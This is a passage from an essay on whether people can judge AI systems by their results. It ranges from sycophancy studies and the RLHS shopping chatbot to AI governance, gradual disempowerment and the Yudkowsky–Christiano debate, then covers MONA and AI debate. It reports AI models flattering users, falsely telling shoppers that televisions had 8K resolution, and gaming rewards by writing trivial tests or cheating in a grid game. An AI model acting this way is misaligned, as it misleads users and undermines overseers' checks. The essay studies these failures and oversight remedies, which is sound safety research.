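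People can also be misled about plain facts. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long passage of text or a short computer program. The training made people approve of more answers without making the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models had become better at selecting evidence that supported a wrong answer, and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple checks people had time to run. These were small models, far behind current ones. More time would presumably have helped the judges, though users are often in a hurry too.

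More recent work has looked at personal advice, where a wrong answer is harder to define. In a paper published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, they then gave participants either flattering or more critical responses about a personal conflict. Those who got the flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those responses as better, trusted them more and were keener to use the system again.

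This is the closest modern case to Plato's cook before the jury of children. The participants knew how the advice felt and judged it honestly. The friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel was best placed to say what was wrong with the advice, but nobody asks that person for a rating.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

If people misjudge advice because they have to guess its consequences, it might help to show them the consequences first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. They distinguish a conversation's foresight value, which is the benefit the user expects given what she believes when the conversation ends, from its hindsight value, which depends on what happens after she acts. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her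 to a better choice.

In Liang and colleagues' shop, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The shopper wanted something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about it. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. A larger language model, rather than real people, played the shopper, predicted the result and gave the ratings.

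The first version learned to mislead. When none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, it told the shopper that two did, while the second version said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, buying a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable one scored −1.

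| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once they knew the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (wanting to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

At first the two groups were about equally satisfied, so participants could not tell good advice from bad while receiving it, but they could very easily once they knew what they had bought. On average, participants with the misleading chatbot would have done better to buy nothing.

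The training also made the chatbot somewhat more truthful on subjects other than shopping, but it had little effect on flattery. One standard measure of how often a model goes along with the user's opinions fell only from 68.5 to 66.7 percent.

Whether a product meets a shopper's need for 8K resolution is unusually easy to simulate, since the product either has it or doesn't. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are harder to predict. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation are less dangerous than mistakes in users' expectations, because the chatbot can't manipulate the simulation. This addresses deception, but a simulation can still leave out harms that its builders don't know about. A simulation of leaded gasoline built in 1923 would have shown motorists a smoothly running engine but not the lead in their children's blood.

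### Do people know whether AI helps them at work?

Someone who uses AI every day in her job ought to be a better judge than a shopper in an experiment, because she knows the work, sees the results and has a strong interest in getting them right. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether such people know if AI makes them faster.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. They expected AI to shorten the work by about 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by about 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

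The programmers could judge the code well, since many had worked on the same projects for years. But they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. Watching a page of code appear in seconds may also leave a stronger impression than spending half an hour correcting it.

The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR's later results point to a gain. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new participants finished them 4 percent faster, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants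 said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment left out much of the work where AI might have helped most.

That reluctance is itself some evidence, and the programmers may have been right about which tasks suited AI even if they misjudged how much time it saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a gain of 6 percent over all tasks, and 12 percent on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A user who can rank tasks this way can use a tool well without knowing its exact benefit, though her employer needs the exact figure to decide what the tool is worth.

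Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Typical estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people with a fast tool may do more tasks that are hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate display for data that nobody consults. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they had read about the earlier experiment. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

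When Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence in a report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) replied that the answers provided little evidence, partly because people are poor at estimating such effects.

People can probably judge an AI system's work better than they can judge how much time it saved them. Suppose an economist asks an AI system for a report on a subject she knows well. She can judge the report as she would a colleague's, and she may notice that it stops at the first explanation or makes the main finding hard to find.

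But she is both a user and an expert, like Aristotle's pilot with his rudder. A client who orders the same report because he couldn't write it himself may be happy with the first explanation. Asking the system to check its own report may not help him much, because language models tend to favour their own output.

### Now, later or not at all

Like a restaurant dinner, most AI products have some qualities that a user can judge at once, some that she can judge only after acting on the product, and some that she can never judge from her own experience.

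| Product | At once | After using it | Not from her own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample in algebra | Whether it is correct, if she can do the algebra | Whether it leads to other discoveries | Little of importance |
| Shopping advice | Whether it is clear and polite | Whether the product does what the chatbot promised | Whether the chatbot left out a better shop |
| Computer program | Whether it works on the cases she tries | Whether it fails on unusual cases or is hard to change | How long she would have taken without AI |
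| Advice about a quarrel | Whether it is comforting | Whether the quarrel ends | Whether franker advice would have ended it sooner |
| Reading of a breast X-ray | How long she waited for it | Whether a cancer appears before the next screening | Whether radiologists alone would have found more |

Most entries in the last column are questions about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can often answer such questions by giving different people different versions and counting the results, as they did in Sweden. AI companies can do this unusually easily because they have millions of users and can vary what each of them gets. But they mostly know what a user did while using the product, and the events in the middle column happen later.

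A company could ask users for a second rating a week or a month later, but fewer would reply, and some would have forgotten which advice they took. The company would also have to want to know what the later ratings showed. In the shopping experiment, the misleading chatbot got a slightly higher rating at the end of the conversation, so a company that used only that rating would have chosen it.

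## Could results hold an AI with governing authority to account?

A shopper who follows a chatbot's bad advice can return the television, but a city that lets an AI system run its water supply may find a mistake much harder to undo, depending on how much authority it has given the system. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of system. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his terms: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of very long-range aims.

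### Advice, commands and open-ended rule

Suppose the city's water pipes are old. Officials could ask both an oracle and an engineer which pipes to replace first, then decide for themselves. Over a few years they would ask hundreds of such questions and could check many of the answers by digging. But a failed repair might be the fault of the officials who carried it out, so even here they would have to work out who caused the result.

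A genie would get a command, such as replacing the pipes in the northern district within a set budget. It would hire the contractors, finish the work and stop. Residents could then inspect the work before anyone issued another command, much as Athenians could at the end of an official's term. Bostrom suggests that a genie could also describe its plan before acting. But residents would then have to predict the results, like Plato's guest before the banquet. The reading-group guide adds that a preview has to leave most things out. If the system has misunderstood what residents care about, the preview may omit the details that matter to them.

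A sovereign might have the task of running the water supply well for the next fifty years. It would never stop and wait for residents to judge its results. Because its aim is so distant, it could also claim that any bad year was necessary for better ones later, and residents would have no easy way to tell whether that was true.

| Kind of system | What people decide | When they can judge it | What they can do about a bad result |
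|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Whether to follow each answer | After acting on an answer | Ignore its next answer |
| Genie | Each command | When it has finished the command | Give it no further commands |
| Sovereign | Whether to appoint it | Only while it continues to act | Dismiss it, if they still can |

Bostrom thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small. A genie commanded to keep the city prosperous will act on that command for a long time before it waits for another. And if officials always do what an oracle advises, the oracle effectively governs the city.

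### Who reports the results?

An Athenian treasurer didn't choose his auditors or write their report. But an AI system that runs a city's services might also collect the figures on those services, answer residents' questions about them and summarise the local news. This could distort the results people see even if nobody intends it. For example, if engineers reward the system when complaints fall, it may earn as much reward by making the complaint form longer as by repairing a pipe.

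A resident would still know that her own tap was dry, but she would depend on the system to learn whether other people's taps were dry and whether the next city was doing better.

Results that appear late are also harder to deal with when the ruler is an AI system. A reservoir planned by one model may fail when that model's tenth successor is in charge. Residents could dismiss the successor, but it didn't make the plan, and they could learn little about it from the old model's record. They might do better to hold the company that supplied the models responsible, if it still exists and its contract makes it liable.

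An AI system is easier to judge than a human ruler in one respect, because people can copy it. In the earlier example, a judge who wanted to be 95 percent sure whether a ruler was good had to watch him for about 37 years. If 37 similar towns used identical copies of one system, and each town's luck was independent, they would produce that much evidence in about a year.

However, the copies would also have the same faults. If every town in the country used the same system, residents could not compare their town with a neighbouring one that was governed differently. They would learn much more if half the towns kept their human officials.

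### Could people still dismiss it?

None of this evidence protects residents who can no longer replace the system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose that power gradually, without any AI system seizing control. They say governments serve people partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A ruler who treats people badly enough loses revenue, and his soldiers may refuse to obey him. In Athens, many of the jurors who audited the generals also rowed the warships that the generals commanded.

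If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the police and the army, a government would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so can give less attention to their people. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for finding out what the law already is.

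Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Citizens who judged it by those results might not notice that they had lost influence until they wanted something the government would not give them.

Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people stay comfortable, but a state that used to depend on their taxes now has leverage over them. Countries that keep people in charge may also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

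*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, identifies their shared assumption that AI continues to advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is reasonable to question, because people who can still vote could use their votes to interrupt AI's advance. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each step brings real benefits, so it is hard to find a majority for stopping at any particular one.

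The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it seems. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil, and it still is one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which covered many decades of countries' oil and mineral income, found no general tendency for that income to make governments more authoritarian, although others, such as Michael Ross, disagree. And even oil states need human soldiers and clerks, so their history is weak evidence either way about what would happen to a government that needed neither.

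### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

If it is too dangerous to wait for results, people might check the system's plans before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks they could not do this with a system much more capable than they are. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that such a system would consider options that people don't think of, and that its plans would take effect in a world that people only partly understand. He adds that if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field, and so could not do what they needed it for.

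He compares these people to someone in the thirteenth century looking at accurate design drawings of an air conditioner. That person could not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can safely test the most dangerous AI systems the way Aristotle's householder would test the machine, by switching it on and feeling the air. People normally solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again, but if the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it.

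Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, agrees with much of this in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get the first critical attempt right, and that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the underlying problem, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. But he thinks Yudkowsky confuses being unable to learn from a fatal failure with being unable to learn beforehand. Christiano thinks people can learn a great deal from earlier experiments and smaller failures. He expects AI to become more capable gradually, with people training and testing it along the way.

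Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Lessons from weaker systems might then fail when people need them.

Christiano replies that in almost every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. Someone who could never design a computer chip can run programs on one and time them. This is close to Aristotle's point about the house and the rudder.

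The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that it holds in general, and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes this as the main difference between his views and Christiano's. He thinks that if he investigated almost any object in his home, he would find it worse than it needed to be, in some way he had never thought to look for. One of his examples is another air conditioner, a portable one with a single hose. It blows some of the room's air outdoors, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere, yet buyers gave such machines good ratings. Christiano thought this reduced the cooling by less than Wentworth claimed.

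If Wentworth is right, even the householder is a weaker judge than Aristotle supposed. He can tell that the room is cooler, but not that a different machine would have cooled it more for the same electricity.

### Which tasks favour which side

Checking is easiest when people know what to check. A theorem's statement specifies this, so mathematicians could quickly confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Successes like that support Christiano's view for problems where people know what to check.

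No such statement exists for much of the work of government. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this point about police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise evidence and draft reports. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. To notice this, an officer would have to know what was missing. Even computer programs are harder to judge than they seem. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which programs that passed automatic tests were often still unfit for use. These cases favour Wentworth, because the hard part is thinking of the right question.

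Checking also gets harder when the maker's work has been shaped by what the checkers approve. Even without this, an honest mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Suppose that reviewers catch 95 percent of bad plans when those plans come from honest mistakes. They would still offer very little protection against a system that considers fifty bad plans, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, and submits one that the reviewers would approve. The chance that at least one of the fifty would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Training can push a system towards bad plans that pass review without anyone intending it, as it pushed chatbots towards flattery.

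Research since 2022 partly supports Christiano's claim about experiments. Researchers have produced and studied flattery, cheating and other failures in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and have found ways to reduce some of them. They have not shown that those remedies would still work on a system that could take control of a city, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

### Rewarding the steps or the result

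Engineers make a similar choice between results and methods when they train AI systems. Outcome supervision rewards a system for its final result, while process supervision rewards it for the steps it takes to get there. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school maths problems. Both kinds of supervision led to similar numbers of right answers, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning when the system was trained with outcome supervision alone.

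In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They trained one program to judge solutions by the final answer, and used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train another to judge every step. Each program then picked the solution it rated best from many attempts at the same problem. The program that judged steps picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the other.

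AI companies nevertheless went on to use outcomes heavily in training, because a computer can easily check the answers to millions of maths and programming problems. DeepSeek-R1's Chinese developers reported in 2025 that they had tried rewarding individual steps, with little success. Judging the steps also depends on the system showing how it really reached its answer, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

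A system that takes several steps towards a result may learn to use an early step to make the final result look better than it is. To address this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* that each step be rewarded according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, whatever happens later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the system is trained to optimize only the current step, while the overseer considers where that step is likely to lead.

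In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed.

Suppose a model writes thorough tests that score 0.9, and the program then passes 60 percent of them, for a total of 1.5. Very easy tests also score 0.9, because they are correct, but the program passes all of them, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary training rewards the total, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA trains the model to write tests using only the first score, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making them easy.

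The real results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned lower scores during training but wrote better programs. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

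MONA is almost the opposite of Aristotle's advice, because the overseer approves a plan and its actual results never affect that approval. It also conflicts with the shopping experiment, in which people judged advice far better once they knew what they had bought. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that experiment and argue that foresight is the safer basis for training very capable systems, since such systems may influence the results that people see. When they let the overseer's approval depend on how the rest of the task turned out in another test, the cheating returned. Hindsight still seems better for simple purchases, but the case for foresight is strongest where the system can affect the measurement.

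A system trained with MONA will not learn good steps that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have produced that move. The system can still surpass its overseer, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step, not think of it. The method therefore relies on Christiano being right about checking, at least for one step at a time. It also does nothing about a single step that looks good but isn't, such as a flattering answer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but offered it as preparation for much more capable ones.

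A real overseer would also make mistakes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined this with a small grid game in which a program can score extra points by cheating. In the original results, a program with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while one with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version of the program still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it very briefly, so longer training might help.

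### Two systems before a human judge

People who can't check a plan themselves could ask another AI system to look for flaws in it, much as they might hire a rival expert. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

In a 2024 test by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that they had read but the judges had not. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after these debates, compared with 60 percent without help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions. Their judges were about 10 percent more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Judges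 who already held mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptical judges.

These questions had known answers, and the debaters could quote evidence that settled them. In a long argument, one side may divide a false claim into so many parts that the other side can't find the faulty one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that addresses this problem, in which one system breaks the claim into parts and the other states how probable each part is. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win without needing vastly more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities, and it's unknown whether arguments about a city's budget meet it.

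A study of simpler kinds of help, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including plans that an AI agent might carry out. In one version, people saw three possible answers from a model, with a short reason for each. The researchers combined three people's judgments on every item.

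Help from the model hardly changed people's overall accuracy, which was 62.5 percent without it and 61.7 percent with it. But the main reason for having a human judge is to correct the model's mistakes, and on the items that the model got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with help. The share of detailed unsafe plans they recognised also fell, from 89.7 to 81.2 percent. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison can't prove the help caused these differences. They also did not test debate, in which a second system with a reason to attack the first one's answer might have made people more critical.

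### What a defender could still ask for

A defender of the user argument can ask for arrangements under which citizens' judgment still counts, even though she can't promise that they will be able to judge a sovereign's whole record.

One option is a limited term, under which the system's authority would end on a fixed date unless citizens renewed it, as an Athenian official's did. The system's supporters would then have to make the case for keeping it, instead of its critics having to organise a campaign to remove it. A limited term also makes a sovereign more like a genie, because it restores the pause in which people can inspect the work. The city should treat each new version of the model as a new official with its own short term. The drawback is that a system with a one-year term might not stay in power long enough to finish a ten-year project, although human governments have the same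 problem.

Citizens should also delegate only what they can take back. They could start with bus timetables and repair schedules, and leave dams until much later. They would need to keep enough trained staff to run the services without the system. They should not give it control of the courts, the police or the elections, because they would need those to dismiss it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect these to be stopgaps, since every restriction reduces the benefit of AI, which gives companies and governments a reason to get around it.

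Independent auditors would have to measure the results. They should collect their own figures and get neither pay nor tools from the system's owner. They could measure whether people still have any influence, as well as how services perform. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex the laws have become, what part AI plays in making policy, and how effective democratic procedures still are. Relins and Birks want national bodies with the independence and authority to produce such evidence for policing and to decide when forces may responsibly use general-purpose AI. They would pause its use in police operations until the evidence exists. By relying on independent auditors, citizens would depend on a different group of experts from the one they were trying to judge.

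The city could also switch the system off for one week a year, on dates its owner doesn't choose. Residents would find out how much worse the buses and water supply were without it, and whether anyone still knew how to run them.
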